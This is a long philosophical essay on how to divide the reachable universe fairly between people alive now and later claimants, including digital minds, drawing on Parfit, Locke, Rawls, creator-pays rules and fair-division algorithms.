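Impersonal principles compare how well people's lives go in each outcome, whoever those people are, so they do not require a victim. If the same number of people would live either way, the world with Ben is better by this standard than the world with Ana, because he has everything she has and a share as well. Parfit supported this approach with the example of a government that can afford only one of two medical programmes. One would treat foetuses for a disabling condition. The other would advise women to delay conception until the risk had passed, so that healthy children were born in place of disabled ones. Parfit thought that if each programme prevented the same number of cases,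 it would make no moral difference which one the government cancelled, even though only the first would benefit children who were going to exist anyway.

The impersonal approach is the simplest explanation of why it is wrong to leave nothing for latecomers. But on this approach the duty isn't owed to anybody, which is a disadvantage for a defender of reserves. If dividing everything at once benefited the present parties enough, those benefits could outweigh the loss, and no latecomer would have a right that ruled out the division.

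Another approach treats latecomers as a class. On this view, "the people of 2150" are worse off if everything is divided now than "the people of 2150" would be with a reserve, even though the phrase refers to different individuals in each case. Parfit doubted that this explained anything, because no familiar moral principle forbids making a description apply to someone less fortunate. Steiner and Vallentyne have a different worry about treating generations as units. If ten people live in one generation and twenty in the next, an equal split between the generations gives each member of the first twice as much as each member of the second.

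The philosopher Anca Gheaus avoids all these difficulties by basing the duty on children who are already alive. She argues that adults owe today's children enough to raise children of their own and to give those children the same opportunity. Each generation must therefore leave enough for indefinitely many later ones, but it owes this to people whose identities are already settled. If space were divided, the duty would protect the descendants of the present parties, perhaps through inheritance instead of a reserve. It doesn't obviously protect digital minds that nobody raises as children.

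### Locke's proviso

Some arguments for a reserve restrict what the present parties may take, so they do not depend on identifying a future person whom the division harms. The oldest comes from John Locke, who held that people can come to own unowned things by working on them. The Prindle Institute gives the example of someone who fells a tree in a common forest and makes it into a birdhouse. Locke's proviso is that anyone who acquires property this way must leave "enough, and as good" for others. If "others" includes people not yet born, the proviso limits how much of space anyone may claim today.

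Steiner and Vallentyne distinguish a weak version, which requires people to leave everyone a decent share, from an egalitarian version, which requires them to leave everyone an equally valuable share. They defend the egalitarian version because nobody made natural resources. This version applies to individuals, so if ten people live now and twenty will live later, each may use up one-thirtieth of the resources, and the present generation may use up a third in total.

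The same calculation for the endowment gives the present parties very little. Newberry's Earth-only scenario has about 10¹⁴ future lives. Divided equally among them, 2 × 10²¹ stars come to about 20 million each, so the eight billion people now alive could together take 0.008% of the endowment. With Newberry's overall estimate of 10³⁰ people still to come, each share is two billionths of a star, and everyone now alive would have sixteen stars between them.

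Steiner and Vallentyne reach their results by assuming a known, finite number of people whose existence does not depend on anyone's choice. This is reasonable for the next few generations on Earth. But most of Newberry's 10³⁰ lives could exist only if someone settled space. Steiner and Vallentyne think that the people who choose to create a newcomer, not everyone else, should normally provide the newcomer's share. The figure of sixteen stars is therefore not a fair estimate of what their theory allows. However, even the Earth-only calculation leaves more than 99.99% of the endowment for later.

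The proviso doesn't always require a physical reserve. Steiner and Vallentyne imagine ten people who find natural resources worth 90 units and take nine units each. When twenty more people arrive, an equal share falls to three units, and the first ten must give up their excess or pay compensation. Likewise, the present parties could claim every galaxy on condition that they later gave most of them back. That arrangement would work for farmland, but an owner who has left for a distant galaxy may be out of reach by the time a latecomer asks for a share.

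The shrinking of the affectable universe also raises the question of whether earlier people must compensate later people for losses that nobody caused. Steiner and Vallentyne discuss a case in which two people live one after the other on a naturally cooling planet, with 100 units of oil between them. Both think that having all the oil would exactly make up for the cold. The philosopher Axel Gosseries suggests that, on a plausible reading of Locke, the first person may use half, because that person did not cause the cooling. Steiner and Vallentyne say that the first person must leave all of it to the second, because what matters is the value of everything each person can use. On their view, if latecomers can reach fewer galaxies than we can, we should leave them a larger share of what remains.

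### Just savings

The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to. They must therefore pick a rate of saving that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. According to Meyer, the resulting just savings principle has two stages. While a society is poor, each generation must save enough to help build just institutions. Once these are secure, people need only preserve them, though Rawls also thought that they should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received.

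The basic requirement might not require reserving any galaxies, since a just society could presumably survive on Earth with the energy of one star. It would still prohibit a division that made a few owners so powerful that just institutions could not last. The further requirement to pass on the equivalent of what one received could demand much more. The present generation has inherited a universe in which nearly everything is unowned. If that counts as something received, this generation would have to leave later people an equivalent opportunity to acquire things, which it would not do by dividing up everything.

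Rawls had in mind a single society that passes land, machinery and institutions from one generation to the next. He mostly assumed a constant population and never discussed the non-identity problem. Savings in such a society can make later people richer, but a galaxy left alone does not grow and may in time move out of reach. Steiner and Vallentyne reject Rawls's savings principle on other grounds, because they see no reason to require people to save for successors who will be better off than they are.

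### The planetary trust

In *The Planetary Trust*, the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss (1984) compares each generation to a trustee who manages property for others. She argues that humanity holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all generations. Each generation may benefit from these resources but must preserve their diversity and pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it.

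Applied to space, this would rule out giving the present parties permanent and unconditional ownership. They might instead receive leases, or the right to use some of a galaxy's energy if they leave the rest for their successors. The duty to preserve diversity might also require them to reserve examples of different kinds of stars and planetary systems, not only the ones that nobody else wanted.

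Weiss designed the trust for a planet that people already live on and that can renew much of what they use. A star burns its fuel whether or not anyone collects the energy, so no trustee can pass it on unchanged. Weiss's generations also inherit the same planet, whereas settlers in different galaxies might eventually lose all contact and have nothing in common to manage. The beneficiaries are human generations, which leaves out digital minds unless someone extends the idea. Weiss's later article, *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024), warns that even on Earth the trust's future is in danger because countries are mostly occupied with short-term problems and national action.

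### Latecomers whose existence is optional

Locke's proviso, just savings and the planetary trust are most persuasive when some people will exist whatever we choose. A policy may decide whether Ana or Ben is born in 2150, but someone will be living on Earth then and will need resources. Parfit called this a same number choice. Whether to settle a distant galaxy is a different number choice, because it affects how many people or digital minds will ever exist. If the galaxy is never settled, nobody will exist there who could have less than enough.

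Feinberg's argument cannot fill this gap, because his contingent rights protect only those who come into existence. The threshold account has the same limit. It forbids creating minds whose lives would fall below the standard, but it does not require anyone to create minds whose lives would be good. Meyer accepts this asymmetry, holding that parents should not have a child they know will be miserable but have no duty to have a happy one for the child's sake.

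Person-affecting views generally agree, because they hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this as being in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". On this view, closing most of the universe for ever would not wrong its possible inhabitants, though it might be unfair to existing people who want to live there. A reserve for newcomers who need not be created makes sense only if someone is likely to create them. The present parties would then have a reason to ensure that the newcomers had enough, either from a reserve or from their creators.

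The total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, gives a different answer. A happy life adds to the total whether or not the person would have existed anyway, so leaving a habitable galaxy empty forever is an enormous loss. This doesn't necessarily support a reserve, because a digital mind that lives well on someone else's star adds as much to the total as one that owns the star. If the present parties would fill their galaxies with happy minds, a supporter of the total view might prefer to give them everything now.

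The total view also has well-known problems. Suppose that one galaxy could support either ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each, or ten trillion people with a well-being of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The totals are one trillion and ten trillion, so the total view favours the larger population. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Ranking outcomes by average well-being avoids it, but then adding a happy latecomer makes the outcome worse whenever the existing owners are happier on average than the latecomer.

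In his last work on the subject, published in 2017, Parfit suggested combining two considerations. One outcome may be better in one way because it benefits people more in total, and another may be better in another way because it benefits each person more. In the example, the total benefit favours ten trillion people and the benefit to each person favours ten billion. Parfit thought that this could be only one of our beliefs about such cases, and Roberts points out that views of this kind have not yet specified how to weigh the two considerations when they conflict.

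## Should whoever creates a new mind provide its share?

The present parties could divide the whole endowment among themselves, on condition that anyone who later creates a new claimant gives it a share of their own holdings. This rule is the strongest alternative to keeping a common reserve for latecomers. Nobody would have to forecast how many people and digital minds will ever live, or guard billions of unowned galaxies until new claimants arrived. The rule also avoids much of the dispute over the rights of people who do not exist, because a share is due only once the new mind exists.

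### Latecomers at the auction

In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who want to divide an uninhabited island equally. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells to spend, and an auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything on the island has a buyer. The result is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases than their own. After the auction, people live with the results of their own choices, so a survivor who develops a taste for champagne can't demand a larger share to pay for it.

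The auction works for a fixed group of bidders. If a couple has a baby a year later, every field already has an owner and the baby has no clamshells. The islanders could hold the auction again with an extra bidder, set some fields aside in advance, or leave the couple to share what they bought with the baby. Dworkin assumed that citizens in general would bear part of the cost of children, through public schools for example, and would contribute to one another's fair shares. Critics think this conflicts with the rest of the theory. They ask why parents should not pay for their children if champagne drinkers must pay for their champagne.

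In *Equal Justice* (1991), Eric Rakowski argued that particular people are responsible for each child's existence. He did not see what right two people had to make everyone else accept less after a fair division by having a child. A second boatload of survivors would be different, because nobody on the island chose to bring them there.

The political philosophers Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, who gave the view its usual name, "parental provision", argued in 1995 that under Dworkin's kind of equality, society need not subsidise parents whose children make everyone better off, but may tax parents whose children leave others with less. Whether having a child reduces other people's shares therefore depends on the circumstances. On the island, for example, a child may grow up to produce more food than it eats.

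In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, Olsaretti cites a case from the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman in which a million people on a spaceship have a million grains of manna. They may have two million children if they invest well enough to have two million grains when the children come of age. But Olsaretti notes that children leave others worse off on balance when nobody can increase the supply of what the children need. Nobody can increase the supply of galaxies, so the case for making creators provide a new mind's share is stronger in space than it is for schools or pensions on Earth.

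### What a creator would owe

Steiner and Vallentyne give the clearest argument for the rule. Two people share natural resources worth 60 units, so each has a right to 30. If one of them uses up 20 units, that person can't ask to split the remaining 40 equally, because the right was to an equal *initial* share. Now suppose that person had instead deliberately created a third adult. Steiner and Vallentyne say it would be just as implausible for the creator to claim a third of the 60 units. The other original person still has a right to 30 and so does the newcomer, so the creator must give the newcomer their entire share.

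Olsaretti compares this with a system in which everyone shares the cost, and extends both to a grandchild:

| | Non-parent | Parent | Child | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares, after the child arrives | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Everyone shares, after the grandchild arrives | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Creator pays, after the child arrives | 30 | 0 | 30 | – |
| Creator pays, after the grandchild arrives | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

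In this strict form of the rule, if eight billion people divided the endowment, there could never be more than eight billion full shares, however many minds came to exist. Human parents could perhaps accept this, since they will die and leave their property to someone anyway. But a digital mind that expected to run for a trillion years would be giving up nearly all of its future.

*Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (Vallentyne 2002) reaches a similar rule by a different route. Vallentyne holds that creators owe their offspring only a life worth living, but that everyone has a general duty to promote equality, which includes helping badly off children. Creators owe other people compensation for making this duty more expensive. Without such compensation, someone could produce "millions through cloning" with lives barely worth living, and everyone else would have to impoverish themselves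 to help. Vallentyne thinks the same principles apply to creating any being with moral standing.

Olsaretti concludes in *Children as negative externalities?* (2017) that parental provision is indefensible. She argues that the possible justifications for it fail, and that having and raising children is unlike other choices for which people should bear the cost. One of her arguments is that if every elderly person draws a pension that other people's children pay for, everyone benefits from children, and fairness to parents may require everyone to share the costs too. *What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* (2014) raises the possibility that each generation has a collective duty to produce the next one. Parents would then be fulfilling this duty on everyone's behalf, and people without children would owe them a contribution.

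These are good reasons to share the burden of providing for an ordinary next generation. They give little support to the claim of someone who makes a million copies to get a million shares.

### One galaxy each, and nine copies

Suppose Clara and David own one galaxy each, and eleven more are about to be released. If nothing else changes, each will receive five and a half galaxies and end up with six and a half. But before the release, Clara makes nine copies of herself.

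A headcount rule now divides the tranche among eleven claimants. Clara and her copies get ten galaxies, and David gets one. Clara's line now has eleven galaxies in total, up from an expected six and a half, while David has only two.

Clara herself may not have gained. If she keeps her first galaxy and each copy keeps its own share, she also ends up with two galaxies instead of six and a half. Copying benefits her only if she cares about the line as a whole or can rely on the copies to use their shares as she wishes. Both are plausible, since the copies begin with her memories and aims. David's best reply is then to make nine copies too. Each line would again have six and a half galaxies, but split among ten members, so each member would have about two thirds of a galaxy.

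The incentive is much stronger in a large population. If eight billion people shared a tenth of the endowment equally, each would get 25 billion stars. One extra copy would bring its maker's line almost another 25 billion, because the loss would be spread across all eight billion people. The copy might need no more power than a light bulb, and it would only have to exist on the day of the count.

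When the critic of *AI 2040* proposed releasing space in shells, an online commenter objected that people would break the process by cloning themselves, or by reproducing very fast and making their offspring loyal to them, perhaps in secret. The critic agreed that this was a weakness and suggested counting all clones of an entity as one entity. The critic added that forcing other kinds of offspring to share their maker's aims could violate the universal rights that *AI 2040* proposes.

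Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a universal basic income. If digital minds had as strong a claim to it as humans, fast copying could soon exhaust the budget, and an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. They doubt that societies would tolerate such fast reproduction even among humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, the law would surely limit how often they did it.

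If whoever creates a new mind must provide its share, Clara's copies have no claim of their own on David's galaxy or on later tranches. Clara's line must split its single galaxy ten ways, which gives each member about ten billion stars. David keeps his whole galaxy, and he and Clara's line each get half of the eleven new ones. Clara might still make the copies, perhaps because she thinks ten lives with ten billion stars each are better than one life with a hundred billion, but their shares would come out of her own.

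Rawls applied similar reasoning to whole peoples. In Olsaretti's summary, two peoples start with equal resources and equal populations. One encourages women to take paid work, its population stops growing, and it becomes richer. The other supports large families and becomes poorer. Rawls thought it would be unjust to make the richer people hand over some of its wealth. By the same logic, a settlement that filled its galaxy with new minds would have no claim on one that had not. But Olsaretti points out that this argument concerns peoples and does not assume that individuals are owed equality, so it cannot establish what parents owe other citizens.

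Splitting one galaxy ten ways is a lenient version of the rule. By Steiner and Vallentyne's reasoning, each copy has a right to as much as David has, so Clara owes nine galaxies and owns one. They hold that newcomers keep their rights even if their creator can't provide their shares, and that everyone else must then make up the difference. If David and the nine copies shared both galaxies equally, each would have a fifth of a galaxy, and David would have lost four fifths of his because of Clara's decision. The rule therefore protects David only if someone makes sure Clara can provide the shares before she makes the copies, or if her copies must accept whatever she has.

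### Poor, careless and unknown creators

If newcomers had to accept whatever their creators had, they would inherit their creators' misfortunes and mistakes. If people could sell their claims to space, as in *AI 2040*, someone might trade two and a half galaxies for a house by the sea and then have children. Vallentyne considers a related complaint, that the rule is hard on poor parents. He thinks parents who had an average start and became poor through their own choices have no grievance, and those who started with less are entitled to help for that reason. This may be a fair answer to the parents, but it doesn't explain why their children should have less because of choices they didn't make.

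Even if all parents provided for their children, shares would become very unequal. If every couple in a family had four children and divided everything equally among them, each person's share would halve with every generation. An initial share of 250 billion stars per person would fall to less than one star after 38 generations, or about 1,100 years. A neighbour who never had children and never died would still have all 250 billion. Digital minds that doubled their numbers every hour and divided their shares equally would have less than one star each after 38 hours.

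One participant in an online debate about dividing up the universe's computing power compared this to American colonists in 1700 dividing up all future wealth. Families with many children would have split their holdings, while those that had few children or left everything to one heir would have kept theirs together. The result would have been extreme inequality, and someone born in 1900 would have had no part in the decisions that caused it.

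Setting a high minimum share would stop the dilution, but it might also prevent the creation of minds that everyone would have been glad to have. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012) study an economic model in which parents care about their children and decide how many to have, while the law sets a minimum that they must transfer to each child. They find that giving property rights to children instead of parents can make the birth rate inefficiently low, because parents bear the cost of a child but cannot claim enough of what the child later earns. The usual economic remedy would be to let parents claim more, but this would be dangerous for digital minds. A mind that owed its creator for its body, its memories and its share of the universe might spend its whole existence working off the debt.

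Creators might also, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, give a digital mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist or that someone press a certain red button once. If a creator only had to ensure that newcomers were satisfied, such a mind would be entitled to nothing.

Measuring the share in resources instead of satisfaction would close that loophole but open another, since the creator could design a mind that was eager to give its galaxy back. Banning such gifts would not be enough, because the mind could keep the galaxy and devote all of its energy to its creator's projects. It is also hard to say when such a design is wrong. Shulman and Bostrom observe that many people would object to parents genetically engineering specific attitudes into a child, but that a digital mind may have no natural default, so its programmers have to give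 it some preferences.

Some newcomers would have no obvious creator. Thousands of people might have contributed to a program that became conscious without anyone intending it, or the company that trained a model might have closed before the model ever ran. Vallentyne bases creators' responsibility on their choices, not on their biological connection to the child. Someone cloned against their will therefore owes the clone nothing special, while fertility clinic staff may count as creators. By this test, a thief who ran a stolen brain scan would have to provide for the resulting mind, and the person scanned would not. But Steiner and Vallentyne restrict their argument to people who create offspring deliberately and with no unexpected results, which leaves accidental creation open. Makers of digital minds could pay into a common insurance fund for such cases, which would be a small reserve.

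The most serious objection is that the first owners would keep their advantage forever. Someone alive in 2040 would own two and a half galaxies because of when they were born, and no later arrival could get as much except by gift, purchase or inheritance. Steiner and Vallentyne's own theory has a partial remedy. They argue that dead people have no rights and so cannot make bequests, so their property returns to the common pool. On Earth this would renew the pool every few decades. It would do little if the owners were digital minds that never died, and even mortal owners could avoid it by arranging, while alive, a transfer that takes effect when they die.

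Another remedy is to limit owners' rights from the start. Dennis (2014) objects to the idea that owning a gallon of oil gives someone the right to waste or destroy it, because each generation has an equal claim on what nature provides. Dennis proposes weaker property rights that allow some exclusive use of a resource and some effects on it. In space this could mean leases instead of permanent ownership, as under the planetary trust. But if galaxies return to common ownership when each lease ends, the present parties have still created a reserve, in which people live until the next release.

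### Mixed rules

Most of these problems come from making one side pay for everything. *Children as Public Goods* points out that a theory of justice in the costs of children must establish who should pay, how much they can be made to pay, and how to divide the money. Several intermediate rules are possible.

A guaranteed minimum would protect newcomers whose creators provide little or nothing. Creators would provide anything above the minimum. One per cent of the endowment is about 200 million galaxies, enough to give one star each to 2 × 10¹⁹ newcomers. But the minimum would have to be small or conditional, because guaranteeing a star to every new mind would be a powerful reason to create more minds.

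Licences would deal with this directly. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or that the state might issue a limited quota of permits. Olsaretti quotes an earlier version of the idea from *On Liberty*, where John Stuart Mill argues that a state does not exceed its legitimate powers by forbidding people to marry until they can show that they have the means to support a family.

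Few people today would accept a law that stopped poor couples from having children, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such limits would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans as they are now. The limits are easier to defend for copying digital minds, because one owner could add a billion claimants in a day. Unlike equal quotas, bonds would let the rich create far more minds than the poor. But either system would need inspectors to find unlicensed minds and officials to decide what to do with them. Deleting those minds would be hard to justify, since they would have done nothing wrong.

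Counting a family of copies as one claimant would remove Clara's incentive to copy herself, without anyone having to inspect her means. The family would get half of the eleven galaxies however many members it had. This is probably the easiest limit to defend for copies made just before a release, but it is harder to defend once they have become separate people. It would also encourage people to make minds that were not quite copies. If an altered memory or a new personality were enough to earn a separate share, Clara would order nine minds that differed from her in those ways but agreed with her about everything.

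A fourth rule would keep a reserve only for latecomers who would exist whatever anyone chose. Under Steiner and Vallentyne's principle, if natural forces had made the third person's arrival inevitable, nobody would be responsible for it, and each of the three people would have a right to 20 of the 60 units. The present parties could apply this to ordinary births by treating the next generation as inevitable, even though particular parents choose to have each child. Copies and specially designed minds would depend on their makers for their shares.

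It is hard to decide how many births count as inevitable. Using a forecast would reward groups expected to grow, and might encourage them to grow faster before the next forecast. A simpler rule would set aside a share from the reserve for one replacement per person and require parents to provide the shares of any further children. Olsaretti mentions that parents who have only one child might be exempt from paying, because their choice need not leave others worse off. A child replaces a parent only if the parent eventually dies, so people who chose to live indefinitely would have to give up the allowance or return part of their own share.

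This last rule combines well with a limit on copies. The reserve could be calculated without estimating the number of digital minds, and a child born in 2150 would not depend on what its great-grandparents did with their galaxies. But the rule treats a designed mind differently from a human child because of how it came into existence, which seems to violate Shulman and Bostrom's principle about origins. A defender could reply that both have the same right to a share and that the only difference is who provides it. This reply works as long as creators actually provide the shares, so the rule would also need bonds or a guaranteed minimum.

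### Would inheritance and gifts be enough?

Perhaps latecomers would do well without any rule. Parents already provide for their children, and people who own galaxies could give generously while keeping almost everything. Someone with 250 billion stars could give away a billion and lose only 0.4% of them. If one person in a thousand gave away 1% of their holdings, 20 quadrillion newcomers could have a star each. Owners might also vote to give newcomers a share of what they hold in common, as shareholders in some Alaska Native corporations have done for people born after the original distribution.

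Voluntary gifts could therefore easily provide a decent minimum for a very large population, but they would be less likely to reach the minds that needed them most. A company that created digital workers might feel no affection for them, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition could push wages down until they barely covered the cost of running the workers' hardware. Such minds would have no savings, no relatives with property and no legal claim on anyone, and a donor in another galaxy might never hear of them.

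Inheritance would also produce very unequal results. An only child of two only children could inherit six people's galaxies, while children from large families might each inherit a small fraction of a galaxy. Steiner and Vallentyne leave open how far justice should restrict such gifts. If people are entitled only to equal natural resources, an owner may give a galaxy to anyone, as long as everyone else already has a fair share. If they are entitled to equal opportunities from all external resources, including what earlier people made, a state may tax gifts that give some people a better start than others. Steiner and Vallentyne think the rate should normally be below 100%, because owners who could pass nothing on would have less reason to build anything worth inheriting.

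## How do future claims compare with those of people alive now?

If gifts and creators won't provide for every latecomer, the present parties have to decide how much to leave in a common reserve. That depends on how they weigh a latecomer's claim against their own. Philosophers mostly use four standards for such comparisons:

- *Equal shares per head.* Everyone gets the same amount, whenever they live.
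- *Enough for each.* Everyone should reach some threshold, and how people divide the rest does not matter.
- *Priority to the worse off.* A benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who has less well-being.
- *Greatest total benefit.* Resources should go wherever they add the most well-being.

Suppose that a trillion latecomers will arrive, with the same needs and abilities as people today. Equal shares would require reserving 99.2% of the endowment for them. If one star is enough for each person, the latecomers need only ten of the 20 billion galaxies, and people alive today can keep the rest. If "enough" means a whole galaxy, no division can meet the standard, because the latecomers alone would need fifty times as many galaxies as the endowment contains.

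Priority and total benefit also favour equal shares in this case if each extra star helps its owner less than the one before. Moving a star from someone with ten billion to someone with one billion then does more good than harm, and this remains true until everyone has the same number. If every star adds the same benefit no matter who owns it, the total is the same however people divide the stars, but priority still favours equality. The standards differ much more when some latecomers gain more from a star than humans do.

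### The arithmetic of equal shares

Let P be the number of people alive at the first division and N the number who come later. Each person's equal share is 1/(P + N) of the endowment, so the fair first tranche is P/(P + N). For the 8.2 billion people now alive, the results are these:

| Latecomers | Fair first tranche | Share per person |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion | 50% | 1.2 galaxies |
| 73.8 billion | 10% | 24 billion stars |
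| 1 trillion | 0.8% | 2 billion stars |
| 100 trillion | 0.008% | 20 million stars |

A first tranche of 10%, as in the schedule from the *AI 2040* supplement, is therefore fair only if about 74 billion people come later. At Newberry's rate of 11 billion lives per century, Earth alone would reach that number in about 670 years.

If a first group divided 10% of the reachable universe, each member would receive about a quarter of a galaxy. If a trillion people came later, giving each of them as much would take 244 billion galaxies, twelve times as many as the reachable universe contains. The reserved 90% would contain only 18 billion galaxies, or 1.8 billion stars for each latecomer, less than a thirteenth of what each person in the first group received.

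N also depends on what planners decide to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mainly counts individuals. It treats estimating how much digital minds matter for welfare as a separate task, which requires predicting how they will be built and whether they will have conscious states. The formula for equal shares requires a count of individuals. Someone who wanted the greatest total benefit would need to know how much well-being each mind could have.

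### Why a fixed schedule cannot keep shares equal

A timetable of fixed percentages sets the size of each tranche before anyone knows how many people will share it. Suppose every tranche is 10% and goes to those who have arrived since the last one. Shares stay equal only if 8.2 billion newcomers arrive each time. Each member of the second group would get a tenth as much as a member of the first if the group had 82 billion members, and about eight times as much if it had one billion. Shares would still be unequal if survivors took part in every tranche, because anyone present at the start would still have a quarter of a galaxy more than those who missed the first tranche.

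Fair division is generally harder when claimants arrive at different times. *Dynamic Fair Division Problem with General Valuations* (2018) cites earlier work on envy-free divisions, in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. Such a division always exists if all the claimants arrive together, but may not exist if they arrive one by one.

One remedy is to make the first tranche small and adjust later ones for what people already hold. If the first tranche is 1%, each present person gets 2.4 billion stars. If only 8.2 billion others ever come, later tranches can raise everyone to 1.2 galaxies. If a trillion come, the remaining 99% gives each of them about two billion stars, so present people have less than a quarter more. The reason to start small is that people could correct an overly large first tranche only by taking galaxies back from their owners.

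Top-ups don't help anyone who dies before the next release. If each generation receives a single share that nobody can later change, planners have to rely on forecasts. Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021) study this problem for emergency supplies in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*. Their example is from spring 2020, when the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had to send scarce medical equipment to some states while keeping enough for others where the pandemic had yet to peak. The goal is to make the lowest *fill rate*, the fraction of a recipient's demand that is met, as high as possible.

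Under the proposed rule, planners count the current claimants, estimate how many are still to come, and release the current group's proportional share of the remaining supply. If every claimant to space wants the same amount, the first release would be P/(P + E) of the supply, where P is the number of current claimants and E is the expected number of later ones. Planners would repeat the calculation at each release, using what they had learned since the last one.

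Manshadi and colleagues prove that no rule can offer a better guarantee. When demand is well above supply and there are *n* groups, the worst-treated group's fill rate, averaged over the possible futures, is at least (n + 1)/2n of the rate everyone would get if total demand were certain to equal its expected value. This is 75% for two groups and 55% for ten, and it never falls below half. In the hardest case, arrivals may stop after any round, and the planner never knows whether the current group is the last. A fixed rate promised in advance can do considerably worse, although it can do better when total demand is fairly predictable.

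A guarantee that holds on average still permits very unequal outcomes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that 8.2 billion latecomers will arrive and a 10% chance that a trillion will. The expected number is about 107 billion, so the formula releases about 7% now. If 8.2 billion come, each gets 13 times as much as a present person. If a trillion come, each present person has nine times as much as a latecomer. A small chance of an enormous population can also dominate the calculation. With Newberry's expected value of 10³⁰ future lives, the formula would again leave about sixteen stars for everyone now alive to share.

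The model also assumes that recipients cannot change the size of their demand or lie about it. Manshadi and colleagues consider this reasonable for a pandemic, but they cite earlier research in which proportional rationing gave buyers a reason to exaggerate their demand. Making copies, as Clara did, would similarly inflate demand. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a political version of this problem, where giving each AI instance one vote would give most power to the digital beings that copied themselves fastest. If voters chose the formula, those beings could also rewrite it. A formula tied to population therefore needs limits on which new minds count, such as the creator-pays rule.

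### Shares that shrink as people arrive

Planners could keep shares closer to equal if they could reduce existing holdings. Computer scientists face a similar problem when new jobs arrive on a shared machine and every reallocation interrupts a job already running. *Dynamic Weighted Fairness with Minimal Disruptions* (Im, Moseley and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier result for equal shares. The basic idea is to give each newcomer half of the largest holding. If planners may change *d* existing holdings for each arrival, they can guarantee everyone at least an equal share divided by (d + 1) ln((d + 1)/d). With one change per arrival, the divisor is about 1.39, so everyone always has at least 72% of an equal share. Allowing ten changes raises that minimum to 95%.

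This guarantee requires no forecast, but it does require owners who will give up half a galaxy when asked and who are close enough to be asked. If the population doubled every century, each owner's equal share would halve every century, whether or not the owner had agreed to the births.

Unequal claims make the task harder. Im and colleagues consider shares proportional to a weight, which for digital minds might represent greater needs. If claimants only arrive, planners can keep everyone within a constant factor of the right share with very few changes to each holding. The number of changes grows in proportion to a function that equals only five for 10⁵⁸ claimants. But if claimants with different weights can also leave, some sequences of arrivals and departures force any fixed procedure to make more and more changes per claimant as the numbers grow. A population of digital minds that owners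 constantly delete and replace might well follow such a sequence.

### Is coming later a reason to get less?

Economists often give less weight to benefits the later they come. Some of their reasons, such as expecting later people to be richer, do not depend on time itself. Pure time preference means giving less weight to a benefit only because it comes later.

Even a low discount rate has large effects over long periods. At 1% a year, a claim that arises in a century counts for 37% of a present claim, and one that arises in a thousand years counts for about 1/21,000. If a trillion people came in a thousand years, their combined claims would count for no more than those of 48 million people today, so the fair first tranche would rise from 0.8% to 99.4%. The choice of 1% would determine almost the entire division, and it is hard to find a reason for that choice that someone born in the year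 3000 should accept. A preference for having one's own pleasures sooner does not entitle anyone to discount the pleasures of others.

Uncertainty is a better reason for caution, because the latecomers may never arrive. Humanity could die out or decide to remain small, and it would be wasteful to leave galaxies empty forever for people who never come. But a one-in-ten chance that someone will exist does not mean that the person, once alive, deserves a tenth of a share. Planners can allow for the uncertainty by stating who gets the reserve if the expected latecomers do not appear. The present parties would then benefit if the future population turned out to be small, while the members of a large one would not get smaller shares just because their existence had been unlikely.

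This approach works less well for doubts about consciousness, which may persist after the minds exist. *Digital minds are most of what matters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of digital sentience would be enormously important because the possible population is so large. By that reasoning, the present parties should reserve most of the endowment for minds that probably feel nothing. Waiting for better evidence would justify setting shares aside, but not yet promising them to digital minds.

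People alive now may also have special duties to one another that they do not have to latecomers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would benefit more. A similar principle might let the living favour one another, but it would not put every living person ahead of every latecomer. Most people would care more about their own unborn grandchild than about a stranger on another continent, and some may come to have closer ties to digital colleagues than to either. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people once used similar claims of group privilege, now discredited, to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

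Loyalty is also a better guide to giving away one's own property than to dividing something nobody owns. A judge may leave her house to her children, but she should not favour them when she divides a stranger's estate. Distant galaxies are more like the stranger's estate, since nobody alive today made them or has been near them.

### Minds that gain more from the same resources

The arithmetic so far treats every claimant as equally able to benefit. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, which seemed to require everyone to give the monsters everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers might build such beings. They use the term *super-beneficiary* for a mind that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

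Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could surpass humans, several of which apply on almost any theory of well-being. Digital minds could reproduce so quickly that their combined claims would be overwhelming, even if each mind gained no more than a human does. They could also need fewer resources to stay alive. For example, the energy that supports one human for a month might support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. And because computer hardware switches far faster than neurons fire, a digital mind could perhaps live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

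Other routes concern pleasure. Human enjoyment fades with repetition, and hunger limits the pleasure of eating. Designers could remove such limits, or make digital minds capable of more intense pleasure than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think this possible. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure, and designers need not copy that imbalance.

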